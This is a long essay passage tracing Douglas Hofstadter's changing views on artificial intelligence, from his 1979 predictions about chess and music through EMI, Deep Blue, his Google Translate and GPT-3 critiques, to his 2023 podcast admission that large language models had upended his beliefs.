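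Hofstadter also asked whether a program would ever write beautiful music. He thought one might, but not soon, because music expresses emotions and the program would need emotions as complex as ours. To compose as Chopin or Bach did, it would have to make its own way through the world and know loneliness, longing and grief. Somebody had suggested to him that a cheap mail-order music box might soon produce pieces that Chopin or Bach could have written had they lived longer, and he called this "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit". About a quarter of a century later, he quoted this remark, the angriest part of the passage, in *Sounds Like Bach*. He later told Melanie Mitchell that he would have staked his life on his speculation about music.

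Hofstadter wrote that he did not know whether machines would ever be more intelligent than people, or whether the idea had any meaning. He argued that our concepts depend on how fast we think, so a creature that thought at a very different speed might have little in common with us.

In his answers about chess and music, Hofstadter assumed that the most impressive things people do draw on the whole mind, so a machine would need a whole mind to do them. This was a reasonable guess in 1979, when people were the only examples and every chess grandmaster could also talk about poetry, at least a little.

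### Deep Blue

The best chess programs of the mid-1970s played like good amateurs. They worked by looking ahead, as their successors did. A typical position allows about 35 legal moves, so the number of lines of play *n* moves long, counting the moves of both players, is roughly

35ⁿ

That makes 1,225 lines of two moves, about 1.5 million of four, and 1.8 billion of six. IBM's Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so it could have examined 1.8 billion in about nine seconds. It actually looked much further ahead than six moves, because it could skip lines that could not change its choice. It scored the positions it reached with a formula and chose the move that led to the best score it could force. It did not need a general ability to grasp abstract concepts or have opinions about poetry.

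Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* after Garry Kasparov beat Deep Blue in their first match, in 1996. Davis recalled that Hofstadter's prediction about chess had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, and he thought Deep Blue had thoroughly disproved it. The program could already beat almost anyone, yet it could not have told you whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

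Davis then argued that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* is largely about the ability to step outside a system and look at it from a higher level. Davis believed that Kasparov had won by doing this, working out where Deep Blue was weak and playing to that weakness.

Kasparov lost the rematch in May 1997, so Davis's best piece of evidence lasted about a year. Davis had allowed for this, writing that even if a later program won, a reasoner who could abstract would have creative and adaptive powers immeasurably beyond one who could not. That was true of Deep Blue, and Brooks later made much the same point when he separated performance from competence. But Hofstadter had claimed something different in the book, that a program limited to chess would never beat everybody. He was wrong, as he told an audience at Google in 2014.

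Accounts differ on how he took the news at the time. Metanexus' *How Deep is Blue?* described him as "particularly perturbed", but in *Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye*, Hofstadter (2001) wrote that he did not feel particularly threatened or upset. He argued that computers had outdone people at calculating the digits of pi decades earlier, and nobody thought less of human beings for it. People had learned that calculation was more mechanical than they had realised, and now they had learned the same about chess.

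This is a sensible thing to say about chess, but if somebody says it every time, no achievement by a machine can ever count as evidence about the mind. Brooks had complained that Dreyfus did this. Hofstadter was in a better position than Dreyfus, since he had always agreed that computers could in principle do everything a mind does. He had also said in advance which case he would find hardest to explain away.

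### EMI's mazurka

In the spring of 1995, Hofstadter came across *Computers and Musical Style*, a book by David Cope, a music professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz. It contained a mazurka, a Polish dance, written in Chopin's style by Cope's program EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence). Hofstadter had revered Chopin all his life and felt certain that nobody could fool him with an imitation. He played the piece through several times on his piano. He noticed a few glitches, but it sounded nostalgic and a little Polish, and he found nothing copied from Chopin. He would have believed anyone who told him a person had written it.

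Cope had been working on EMI since 1981. The program starts from a set of pieces by one composer, finds the structures that recur in them, chops the pieces up and puts the fragments together in a new order. Hofstadter summarised the rules for joining them as two constraints:

- Each voice should flow from note to note much as voices do in the source pieces.
- Each fragment should go in a position like the one it had in its source.

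Hofstadter compared EMI's way of assembling music from fragments to a jigsaw puzzle, in which the edges of each piece must fit its neighbours and the picture on it must make sense where it lies. Similarly, a fragment's opening notes should continue smoothly from whatever comes before it, and a fragment that ended a phrase in a real mazurka should end a phrase in the new one. Hofstadter thought that neither constraint would be very impressive alone but that the two were powerful together. He admitted that he would have paid EMI little or no attention if he had only read about its design.

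Over the following months he lectured about EMI around the United States and Canada. At these lectures he had someone play several short two-voice pieces, told the audience that at least one was by Bach and at least one by EMI, and took a vote. Usually about two-thirds picked out the real Bach. The people who got it wrong were not always the less sophisticated ones.

Hofstadter gave the same test at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, with one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI. By his account, nearly all the composition and music theory faculty took EMI's mazurka for Chopin's, and Chopin's for the computer's. Mitchell, retelling the story, says only that many did. Kala Pierson, a student who had voted the same way as most of her friends, wrote to him that there was "a collective gasp" when he gave the answer. She called it a thing of beauty to see so many theorists, and herself,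 shocked out of their smugness.

If the Eastman listeners had been unable to tell the pieces apart, they would have split about evenly. Nearly all of the faculty gave the same wrong answer, so they must have heard a difference and misinterpreted it. The most likely explanation is EMI's design. A program that looks for recurring patterns in Chopin's work and builds a piece from them will produce something very typical of Chopin. The genuine mazurka was little known, and a real composer is free to be untypical. The vote therefore shows that EMI was extremely good at sounding like Chopin, but not that it composed as well as he did. It was also a single vote on one pair of short pieces, and in the Bach tests most people chose correctly.

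Hofstadter did not look for a way out along these lines. He thought that dismissing EMI as trivial or unmusical would be cowardly and dishonest, because the piece had moved him before he had any theory about it. The program had never heard a note or lived a moment of life. In his gloomier moods he saw three possible conclusions, each worse than the one before:

1. Chopin was a lot shallower than he had thought.
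2. Music was a lot shallower than he had thought.
3. The human mind was a lot shallower than he had thought.

He wrote that losing Chopin in this way would be an inconceivable grief, because he had thought of Chopin as a deeply feeling artist and would have to see him as merely a fluent artisan. The last possibility would be "the ultimate affront to human dignity". It would mean that a handful of chips could bypass the brain's 100 billion neurons and roughly ten quadrillion connections.

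Hofstadter's three explanations leave out the possibility that the feeling in EMI's mazurka is Chopin's own. Chopin turned his life into music, and his phrases still carry that feeling when a program rearranges them. EMI could do nothing without the pieces people gave it, so nobody has to think less of Chopin because of its mazurka. EMI also did not refute what Hofstadter wrote in 1979, when he allowed for programs that would forge the style of earlier composers but predicted that computers would produce no new kinds of beauty for a long time.

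But this explanation supports only part of his earlier view. He had thought musical expression involved much more than rules of syntax could capture, yet a program that followed rules had produced something he found expressive. Even if the material was Chopin's, the program understood none of it and still arranged it well enough to move an expert, so the skill of arranging, at least, required less of a mind than he had supposed.

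On his lecture tour, Hofstadter was most surprised that hardly anybody else seemed worried by an idea he found humiliating, even nightmarish. His audiences found it interesting.

### Who will be we?

By then he had been thinking for some years about machines that might replace people altogether. In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (Horgan, 2025), he told the science journalist John Horgan about one of his essays on the subject, "Who will be we, in 2493?", which he thought he had written in 1993. In it he took up Hans Moravec's idea that intelligent machines will be our "mind children", and asked whether they would count as "us" in the way that our great-great-grandchildren will.

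Intelligent machines might have some claim to count as "us". We call our distant descendants "us", but genes can't be the whole reason, because a great-great-grandchild inherits only about a sixteenth of any one great-great-grandparent's genes. We also expect our descendants to share our language, some of our values and perhaps a taste for Chopin, and a machine could in principle inherit all of those. Moravec would have readily agreed that machines could count as "us". Brooks avoided the question by predicting that humans and machines would merge. Hofstadter had no comfortable answer, because his own theory made the self a pattern that could exist in any material. He therefore couldn't exclude machines for being made of silicon.

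A few years later Hofstadter changed the title to "Who will be we, in 2093?", bringing the date forward by four centuries. He didn't tell Horgan why. The change came around the time of EMI, Deep Blue and the books in which Moravec and Kurzweil predicted human-level machines within a few decades, which may explain it. The new date also suits the comparison with great-great-grandchildren better, since he puts them about a hundred years ahead.

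He also organised symposia on superintelligent machines, at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford on 1 April 2000. The Stanford symposium was free and open to the public. Kevin Kelly, one of the speakers, wrote in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* that the title's question was a serious one. Slashdot's *Spiritual Robots Symposium* announced the Stanford event as a discussion of whether computers would outstrip us "intellectually and spiritually" within a few decades. Kurzweil and Moravec took part, as did Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who had just published a long warning about robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Other participants were John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, and John Koza, who bred computer programs by copying, mixing and selecting them. Kaplan's *Unofficial Notes* records Koza's calculation that the brain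 has about 10¹² connections, each handling information in about a millisecond, which makes 10¹⁵ operations a second. Koza called a second's worth of this a "brain-second", and said that his experiments began to match human results when they used between one and three of them. Moravec's estimate of the brain's power was a hundred times lower, so by his estimate one of Koza's brain-seconds would be 100 seconds of thought.

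Koza's claim was awkward for Hofstadter in the same way as EMI, because programs can also be bred to get results without anyone understanding how a mind gets them. This method improves as computers get cheaper, and Hofstadter named both trends in the title of a 2005 essay, "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity". The philosopher David Chalmers, a former student of his, reviewed the subject in 2010 and listed the essay among the few discussions of superintelligent machines by academics.

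Few scientists of Hofstadter's standing had taken that much trouble over an idea they thought unlikely. He gave some of his reasons to the magazine American Scientist in 2007. He found the books of Kurzweil and Moravec a bizarre mixture of solid and crazy ideas, and compared them to very good food blended with dog excrement so thoroughly that nobody could separate the two. He added that Kurzweil and Moravec were not stupid, and he could have ignored their books if they had been pure nonsense.

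He also spoke at the first Singularity Summit in 2006, after which at least one person wrongly thought he was a mysterian, someone who holds that the mind is impossible to understand. In the 2001 essay he had written that he could imagine thought in silicon as easily as in carbon, with emotions and an inner life. He expected real AI to come when the same degree of complexity and the same general kind of mental architecture existed in new hardware. He did not expect full human intelligence to emerge from "something far simpler, architecturally speaking, than a human brain".

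### Two interviews and a date

Hofstadter gave his fullest account of his feelings about AI in a September 2007 interview for an Israeli online magazine, published in English the following June. Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder (2008), in *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following "I am a Strange Loop"*, asked whether the slow progress of AI had disappointed him. He said it had not, and that he would have been "extremely upset" if anyone had come close to human intelligence in thirty years, because it would have made him fear that our minds were not deep. He supposed that intelligent machines would come eventually, but didn't want to be around when they did. "I prefer living in a world where computers are still very very stupid," he said, adding that he greatly enjoyed laughing at the inflexibility of the programs he and his students wrote.

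Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008) passed on the remark the day after the English version came out. Many people therefore read it in the same month as his answer to IEEE Spectrum, although the remark was nine months older.

The interviewers also asked about Kurzweil's hope of surviving death by mind uploading. Hofstadter described a method in which trillions of tiny robots would travel through the brain's blood vessels and report how its neurons are connected, and a computer would run the resulting model. He pointed out that this would make cognitive science unnecessary, since nobody would have to understand the mind to copy it.

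Hofstadter had just told the same interviewers that if a soul is a pattern, then the soul exists wherever the pattern exists in enough detail, so he did not object that the copy would be a fake. He said that a soul on its own would go crazy and would need a complex world with other souls in it, though he granted that Kurzweil had thought of that and planned virtual worlds. His real objections were that such copying would be the end of humanity as we know it, that the wish to live forever was selfish, and that it would not happen for a very long time. When he had to say how long, he answered, "Centuries, at least. But I don't know."

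In June 2008, Zorpette and Horgan published Hofstadter's views on the singularity in Spectrum, along with those of other technologists. Hofstadter doubted that it would happen "in the next couple of centuries", because life and intelligence are far more complex than the singularitarians seem to believe. He thought the consequences would be enormous if it did, because humans would no longer be the highest form of sentient being on the planet.

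His dates do not move in one direction:

| When | What he wrote or said | Time ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | "Who will be we, in 2493?" | 500 years |
| A few years later | "Who will be we, in 2093?" | About 100 years |
| 2000 | A symposium on whether robots will replace humanity by 2100 | 100 years |
| 2007 | "Centuries, at least" for Kurzweil's vision | 200 years or more |
| 2008 | Doubts the singularity in the next couple of centuries | 200 years or more |

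Hofstadter's 2008 answer is hard to reconcile with the title that mentions 2093. If he expected nothing of the kind before about 2200, he had no obvious reason to move his essay about our successors from 2493 to 2093.

The two positions don't contradict each other. The title is a question, the magazine answer is a forecast, and a person can doubt something without ruling it out. Someone who saw one chance in ten of machines replacing us by 2093 could truthfully say that he doubted it and still think the chance was worth an essay and two symposia. Hofstadter never gave a probability, though, so nobody can tell whether this was his view. He may have been more frightened on some days than on others. He had told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder that he was not a futurologist in the least, and the table tends to support that.

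### What he thought and what he wanted

Hofstadter told the same interviewers that Kurzweil was terrified of his own mortality, and that "desperate hopes" clouded his scientific objectivity. The charge is fair, but it also applies to Hofstadter. Kurzweil wanted the machines to come in time to save him, while Hofstadter admitted wanting them to come so late that they would never make him think less of Chopin or Einstein. He described his long forecast as a kind of optimism, because it expressed a high opinion of the human mind.

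Hofstadter wanted his forecast to be true, but that doesn't make it wrong, and his reason for it, the complexity of the brain, can be judged separately. The brain has an enormous number of parts, which interact on many levels, and nobody in 2008 knew how it produced a thought. If a machine must match that complexity to be intelligent, and engineers must understand it before they can match it, a wait of centuries is quite believable. But either assumption could be false, and he had already met cases that cast doubt on both.

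EMI bears on whether a machine needs the complexity. It did something Hofstadter had thought required a whole human life, using a method he could summarise in two lines. He could reply that one skill is not a mind, and that a mind would take a great many programs like EMI. That was a strong reply in 2008, when no program did much outside its own speciality.

In the interview, Hofstadter saw that Kurzweil's tiny robots would make it unnecessary to understand the brain, but he did not say what then justified his "centuries". The brain's complexity would still make the scan and the simulation bigger jobs, but cheaper computers can gradually overcome that obstacle, whereas they cannot make up for a lack of understanding. He could have objected that nobody knew how to build the robots or what they would need to measure. Other contributors to the Spectrum report said much the same about the brain.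 Hofstadter talked about Kurzweil's motives instead.

Hofstadter's response to EMI is the best evidence that his wishes did not entirely govern his judgment. He hated what the program seemed to show, yet he spent months giving lectures around the country that made the case for it as strongly as he could. They included an experiment that was likely to embarrass people who agreed with him. Someone who only wanted reassurance would not have given those lectures. His wishes could more easily have influenced his forecast, because no one who makes a forecast two centuries long will live to be embarrassed by it.

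His moral views made things harder for him. He believes that souls come in sizes, and he half-jokingly measures them in "hunekers", after James Huneker, a critic who warned small-souled men off a difficult piece by Chopin. For about twenty years he ate no mammals, and while writing *I Am a Strange Loop*, his 2007 book on the self, he gave up eating all animals. He respects a being according to how much of an inner life it has, whatever it is made of. By that standard, a machine with a larger soul than ours would deserve more consideration than we do, and "the highest form of sentient beings" on the planet would be something to admire.

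Hofstadter didn't accept that conclusion, and it is not clear that he had an argument against it. When the interviewers asked why he cared about souls at all if the self was an illusion, he said he could not explain it completely rationally. He felt much the same about the machines. The new world that Kurzweil and Moravec looked forward to was repugnant to him, and he said even thinking about the singularity gave him "the creeps".

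## Hofstadter's private alarm and public criticism of AI, 2014–2022

In May 2014 Hofstadter told about twenty engineers at Google that AI terrified him. Over the next eight years he published articles making fun of the kind of program they were building. His former student Melanie Mitchell did not publish her account of the speech until 2019, so until then readers mostly saw the mockery. One admirer, writing in *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), was not surprised by Hofstadter's attack on Google Translate, because Hofstadter had said very similar things about AI before.

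### The meeting at Google

Mitchell describes the meeting in "Terrified", the prologue to *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had recently left a senior post at Microsoft to help lead Google's work on machine intelligence, had invited Hofstadter to talk with a group of Google's AI researchers. When the researchers introduced themselves, several said that reading *Gödel, Escher, Bach* when they were young had drawn them into the field.

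Hofstadter stood up to make some remarks about AI research, and Google's in particular. He said, "I am terrified. Terrified."

Hofstadter told the engineers about his failed prediction on chess and about EMI, the program that had written a convincing Chopin mazurka. He called EMI the quintessential example of his fears. He then discussed Google's work on speech recognition, translation and computer-generated art, and its embrace of Kurzweil and his vision of the singularity. Hofstadter strongly doubted that vision, but thought Kurzweil might be wrong only about the timescale. In that case, he said, "We'll think nothing is happening and all of a sudden" computers will be smarter than us. He did not want this to happen soon, because he did not want his children to be "left in the dust". He ended by saying he was bewildered that people were "rushing ahead blindly and deliriously in creating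 these things".

Mitchell saw that people in the room were mystified, even embarrassed. None of this frightened them, and it was old news to them. Several predicted human-level AI within about thirty years, largely because of Google's own work on deep learning. Their calm can't have reassured Hofstadter, since they expected what he dreaded and did not mind. Mitchell thought human-level AI was more than a century away, and she left confused by both sides.

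Melanie Mitchell had known Hofstadter for decades, so she was well placed to judge how unusual his speech was. Before it, she had not realised how strongly he felt about AI. She told Quanta Magazine (*Melanie Mitchell Takes AI Research Back to Its Roots*) that she was teaching high school mathematics when *Gödel, Escher, Bach* persuaded her to become an AI researcher, although she had never taken a computer science class. Hofstadter ignored her letter and phone messages, but answered when she tried his office at ten at night.

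According to her note, however, the quotations come from an interview she did with him after the meeting, and accurately convey the content and tone of what he said at the meeting. The note comes just after "I am terrified. Terrified.", so he may have said those words in the room. The longer remarks are what he told her, a friend, after he had had time to think about how the engineers reacted.

### What frightened him

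Mitchell concluded that Hofstadter was afraid that intelligence, creativity, emotions and perhaps even consciousness would be too easy to produce, and that a "bag of tricks" would turn out to explain the human spirit. He told her that if a small chip could trivialise minds like Chopin's and Bach's, it would destroy his sense of what humanity is about. She concluded that he was not afraid of AI becoming too smart, too malicious or too useful.

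Mitchell's explanation accounts for Hofstadter's reaction to EMI very well, but it doesn't fit what he said about Kurzweil. "We will be superseded," he told her. "We will be relics." These remarks express a fear of machines becoming too smart, which is one of the fears Mitchell ruled out.

A person can fear that the human mind is shallow without fearing that machines will surpass it, and vice versa. EMI lowered Hofstadter's opinion of music without putting any composer out of work. If engineers spent three centuries building a mind as intricate as ours and it then outdid us at everything, our descendants would be relics, but nobody could conclude that the human mind was shallow.

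Hofstadter's fears were connected. He had expected intelligent machines to take centuries because he thought the mind was enormously complex. If a bag of tricks was enough, they might arrive while his children were alive. Mitchell later described his worry more broadly in a podcast interview, saying that he did not want machines to make the human race irrelevant. But she was right that he did not fear malicious machines, since nothing she quotes him as saying involves one.

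Hofstadter also spoke publicly about his fear that computers would supersede humans. In Quartz's *Q&A* (2017), he said that he used to imagine computer intelligence approaching human intelligence as a curve approaches a straight line, always from below. After the victories of Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best players of the board game Go, he had begun to wonder whether the curve would cross the line and keep rising. He was frightened that humans might become to computers "as cockroaches or fleas are to us". In the same interview he said that the AI of the time was not intelligent, and gave the example of a German sentence about a maid bringing in the soup, which Google Translate had turned into "The maid entered the soup."

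### Testing Google Translate

Hofstadter had been collecting such mistakes for some time. In May 2017, as he recorded in *The Soggy Soup Maid*, he e-mailed friends around the world about a human translation and a machine translation of a novella by the Austrian writer Franz Grillparzer. In the subject line, he asked whether the glass was half-empty or half-full.

He gave his own answer in The Atlantic on 30 January 2018. Google had recently moved its translation service to deep neural networks, and journalists were suggesting that human translators would soon do little except correct the machine's mistakes. Hofstadter (2018), in *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, wrote that this idea frightened and revolted him. He had once spent a year translating Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into English verse, and he thought of translation as an art that draws on a lifetime of experience.

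Hofstadter's first test of Google Translate was a short remark about a couple who own two of everything. In French, the words for "his" and "her" agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so *sa voiture* can mean either "his car" or "her car". A good translator has to add something to keep the contrast, but Google Translate did not. Hofstadter then wrote his own French version, adding *à elle* ("hers") and *à lui* ("his") to make the owners clear, and had the program translate it back into English.

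| Original English | Google's French | Hofstadter's French | Google's English from his French |
|---|---|---|---|
| his car and her car | sa voiture et sa voiture | sa voiture à elle et sa voiture à lui | his own car and his own car |
| his towels and her towels | ses serviettes et ses serviettes | ses serviettes à elle et ses serviettes à lui | his own towels and his own towels |
| his library and hers | sa bibliothèque et les siennes | sa bibliothèque à elle et sa bibliothèque à lui | his own library and his own library |

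The translation back into English is the more serious failure. When translating into French, the program left out a distinction that French does not normally make. Hofstadter then spelled out the distinction in French, and the program still translated the woman's car as the man's. As one reader of the blog Language Log pointed out, "his own" is a reasonable way to render the emphasis in *à lui*. But *à elle* can only refer to a woman.

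Hofstadter concluded that the program did not know that words stand for things. It had processed a great deal of text about couples and towels, but did not understand why anyone would own towels marked "his" and "hers".

In Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018), the Sinologist Victor Mair checked the Chinese part of Hofstadter's article. Hofstadter had chosen a passage from a memoir by the playwright Yang Jiang, in which her husband joins a committee translating Mao's works while continuing to supervise graduate students. Google Translate described him as a graduate student. Mair ran the passage through an ordinary version of the program and got the same mistake. He agreed that the translations were poor, but thought that people use these programs to get the gist and that nobody in their right mind would expect a machine to match a skilled human translator.

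Readers found problems with the German test as well. Hofstadter's translation described young scholars in 1920s Vienna as the most likely to lose their jobs. One reader pointed out that the German word, *schutzlosesten*, means the most defenceless. Google Translate had written "most vulnerable", which is closer. Another reader thought an odd spelling in the German text had made the program mistake a noun for the verb "to ask", which would explain one of its worst sentences.

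A doctoral student in language processing objected more fundamentally that Hofstadter was guessing when he blamed each error on matching words with words, because he had not looked inside the program. The student added that Google's engineers had designed the new system to capture the meaning of whole sentences. Hofstadter had shown that the program often failed to do this, but not that it was incapable of it.

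The distinction matters because of a prediction Hofstadter made in the same article. A friend had asked whether the program would translate almost perfectly with a million or a billion times more data. Hofstadter said no, because the whole problem was its lack of ideas, and more data would not produce them. Large language models have since learned to translate from vastly more text, and the partly language-independent representation that surprised Brooks seems a good deal like the beginnings of the ideas Hofstadter said more data could not produce.

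Hofstadter's best evidence is a phrase in the Chinese memoir that literally means something like "south book room go walk". He did not know the phrase, but he could see that the literal reading made no sense, so he looked it up and found that it was the title of an aide who helped the Qing emperors write official statements. Google Translate, which had no way to detect that it was missing the meaning, rendered the phrase as "South study walking".

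### Nonsense questions for GPT-3

Four years later, Hofstadter made the same complaint about GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. The Economist published opposing essays on whether such systems might be conscious. In *Artificial neural networks are making strides towards consciousness, according to Blaise Agüera*, Agüera y Arcas (2022), who had organised the 2014 meeting, wrote that recent progress seemed different in kind from what had come before. Hofstadter made the case against consciousness in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*.

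He began with praise. Neural networks now wrote fluent prose, predicted how proteins fold and translated difficult passages in a split second, and he had "never expected (or wished)" to see any of it in his lifetime. But he and his colleague David Bender had been asking GPT-3 absurd questions, and it had answered them all as though they made sense:

| What they asked about | GPT-3's answer |
|---|---|
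| The world record for walking across the English Channel | 18 hours and 33 minutes |
| When the Golden Gate Bridge was moved across Egypt for the second time | October 2016 |
| When Egypt was moved across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time | 13 October 2017 |
| What fried eggs eat for breakfast | Typically toast and fruit |
| Why the number of President Obama's friends is not prime | Obama himself is not a prime number |
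| The number of pieces of sound in a typical cumulonimbus cloud | Around 1,000 |
| The number of cumulus clouds in a mile-high vase | About 1,500 |
| How many parts a violin breaks into when a jelly bean lands on it | Four |
| How many parts the Andromeda galaxy breaks into when a grain of salt lands on it | An infinite number |

Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about. He thought there were no concepts behind its words, only an enormous amount of text.

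The post *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* soon described a test of this. The writer told GPT-3 that some questions would be nonsense and that it should answer those with "yo be real". He tossed a coin before each question to decide whether to ask a real or a nonsensical one, and published his first and only attempt. GPT-3 reliably told the two kinds apart. The writer also noted that the Channel question is not quite nonsense, since a Sudanese refugee had walked nearly all the way across in 2015 through the Channel Tunnel.

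A commenter argued that the warning had made the task far easier. Almost nobody asks nonsense questions, so GPT-3 would normally need very strong evidence before it treated a question as one. The argument can be put in numbers, using the rule that

odds after seeing the question = odds before × strength of the evidence

Being 80 percent sure that a question is nonsense means reaching odds of 4 to 1. The commenter guessed that without a warning the chance of nonsense is about 1 in 10,000, so the evidence in the question would have to favour nonsense by about 40,000 to 1. With the warning the chance might be 1 in 3, and evidence of 8 to 1 would be enough. A program could find that much evidence with simple tricks, such as checking how rarely people write about transporting Egypt. To pass without a warning, it would need to use some facts about bridges and countries.

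Others replied that GPT-3 had been continuing the text plausibly, not judging the questions, and that a quiz with one silly answer will plausibly contain more. One compared it to a student bluffing through an exam. Further tests gave mixed results. In one, GPT-3 labelled a question about President Harding's great-grandparents as nonsense, apparently because it could not supply the answer. It did much better when another reader set it to pick the best of twenty attempts, and several times answered that there was no record of what he had asked about.

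So GPT-3 had some information that separated sense from nonsense, contrary to Hofstadter's claim, but it used that information poorly unless asked to. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than six months after his article. Two commenters on the same post reported that it passed the harder version of the test, handling Hofstadter's questions correctly without any warning. OpenAI had collected most of ChatGPT's training text before the article came out, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have learned the answers there. It still made up answers to other questions.

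Hofstadter wrote that a network combining vision, hearing, physical action and language might eventually recognise absurd questions. ChatGPT did so with text alone when asked about fried eggs. But Hofstadter did not think this ability would make a system conscious. For that, he thought, it would have to know its own habits, strengths and weaknesses as well as we know ours, which is the strange loop he had been writing about since 1979.

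It does make the claim about concepts harder to defend. Agüera y Arcas argued in another essay that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". Hofstadter tested for understanding by asking nonsense questions, so if a program passes, he has to credit it with some understanding or explain why the test was a bad one.

Hofstadter was still looking for failures that September, when Inference Review published his essay "Wacky Jabber". He wrote a paragraph of invented words in the style of Swedish and gave it to Google Translate, DeepL and the Chinese company Baidu. Each turned it into a different piece of solemn English gibberish. Mind Matters' *What Happens When You Feed a Translation Program Utter Nonsense?* (2022) quotes him as saying that he enjoyed making fun of these programs "although — or perhaps because" they had improved greatly.

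Mind Matters used the essay to argue that telling sense from nonsense is not a matter of computation. Hofstadter had argued the opposite for forty years, and had written in The Atlantic that machines might one day think, be funny and feel nostalgic.

### Why he feared AI and mocked it

The simplest explanation is that he thought the programs of the day were weak but that later ones might not be. These beliefs are consistent, and he expressed both within a few minutes in the Quartz interview. But this doesn't explain why the failures comforted him. When Google Translate muddled the passage about towels, he was "relieved to see" that machines were not close to replacing translators. Yet in 2014 he had worried that nothing would seem to be happening until computers suddenly overtook us. If he still expected that, a bad translation should have given him little comfort.

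Hofstadter also hoped that he was right. He told readers of The Atlantic that he tested these programs partly out of terror that the "nightmare" might be close, partly to reassure himself that it wasn't, and partly because he thought it important to resist exaggerated claims about AI. He ended by saying that real machine translation was extremely far away, or at least that he "fervently" hoped so.

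The hope seems to have affected his methods more than his honesty. The mistakes he reported were real, and he praised what the programs did well. But he had tested EMI by playing pieces to audiences who did not know which were the program's and letting them vote. With Google Translate, he chose the passages and judged the translations himself, knowing which was the machine's. He dismissed graphs of translation quality as pseudoscience, though these graphs measure, if crudely, how fast the programs are improving, which was what he feared.

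The settings account for some of the difference in tone. At Google, Hofstadter was talking to people who could slow their work down, and he spoke about where it might lead. In The Economist the question was whether existing networks were conscious, and The Atlantic's readers had been hearing that human translators were finished. Both subjects invited criticism. But he brought up his terror in the Atlantic article without being asked, so the settings can't be the main reason. They mostly affected whether people remembered his alarm or his criticism.

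His forecast was changing too. In 2007 he had put Kurzweil's vision "centuries, at least" away. In the Economist article he wrote that a network that knew itself as we do was "at least decades away", perhaps more. The two forecasts were about somewhat different things, but a conscious machine is hardly a smaller achievement than the copied brains he discussed in 2007. He asked readers not to hold him to the new estimate, because the world was changing faster than he had ever expected.

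## Hofstadter's public change of mind, 2023 onward

Hofstadter abandoned that estimate within about a year. ChatGPT appeared a few months after his article, and OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. In June 2023 Amy Jo Kim talked to him in *Doug Hofstadter*, an episode of her podcast Getting2Alpha, about how he came to write *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and then about AI. Her partner had known him since 1975, and he spoke as freely in public as he had to Google's engineers in 2014.

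### The podcast

Hofstadter came to the subject through a program he had written in the mid-1960s, which made sentences by taking random paths through a network of grammatical rules and inserting random nouns and verbs. Some of the results were long and funny, and some sounded fairly meaningful, so he wondered what his own sentences had that these lacked. He decided that symbols have meaning when they track things in the real world consistently and over a long time, which the program's words did not do.

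Hofstadter told Kim that the words of systems like ChatGPT now did a great deal of this tracking, and he thought it was a mistake to call everything they produce inherently meaningless. He reasoned that if there is meaning, there are ideas; if there are ideas, there is thinking; and if there is thinking, there is "some degree of consciousness". He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knew where on it we were. He had recently seen ChatGPT offer a proof that 3*n* + 1 is odd for every whole number *n*, which is false for *n* = 1, but he thought such nonsense was becoming rarer.

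The first step is the strongest, because anyone can check whether a system's words fit the facts. The last is the weakest, and Hofstadter had taken the opposite view a year earlier. He wrote in The Economist in 2022 that he was "at present very sceptical" of any consciousness in networks like GPT-3, and that a conscious network would need to know its own habits and weaknesses as we know ours. He told Kim that it "feels like there is something more there", something that merits the word "I", but he did not say that GPT-4 had met this condition.

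As evidence that he had been wrong about AI, Hofstadter cited Deep Blue's victory at chess, the programs that beat the best Go players, better translation, sensible answers to difficult questions, and even poetry. He had learned to program around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program, and had thought of AI as the art of making very rigid systems behave as if they were fluid. He had expected that to take hundreds of years.

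Hofstadter had known about the chess and Go results for years when he wrote in 2022 that a conscious network was at least decades away. Only the last items on the list were recent. But each earlier surprise had been easier to explain away on its own, and he said the accelerating pace had caught him off guard.

Hofstadter called it "a very traumatic experience" to have his core beliefs collapse, especially when humanity might soon be eclipsed. When people asked what he meant by "soon", part of him said five years, part said twenty, and part had no idea. He did not know whether the machines would destroy humanity, but he thought it "certainly conceivable". If they didn't, he said, humanity would still become a very small phenomenon beside something far more intelligent and "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches".

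Hofstadter had already made the cockroach comparison in a 2017 interview with Quartz, when he was only beginning to wonder whether computers would surpass us. By 2023 he thought they might do so very soon, although he told Kim that existing systems still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people.

The speed of these systems frightened Hofstadter most. He guessed that GPT-4 might need a second for something that would take him an hour, which would make it 3,600 times faster. Later in the conversation he said that such systems were a billion times faster than he was. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly 300,000, so they were clearly not measurements.

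Hofstadter said that if people handed the baton to their successors over hundreds of years, "that might be okay". This was milder than his view in 2007, when he found the future described by Kurzweil and Moravec repugnant even though he thought it was centuries away. By 2023 he objected mainly to the idea of it arriving within a few years, "like a tidal wave".

Hofstadter also said that he thought about AI practically every day and that it depressed him as nothing had for a very long time. He felt inferior to systems that knew so much more than he did. It almost seemed to him that machines would soon eclipse us "and rightly so", because people forget things, confuse things and contradict themselves. In 2007 he had resisted any suggestion that better minds would deserve to take our place. But forgetfulness is a poor reason to give way to machines, since by his own account a being earns respect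 through its inner life, which a bad memory does not diminish.

### One-way networks and strange loops

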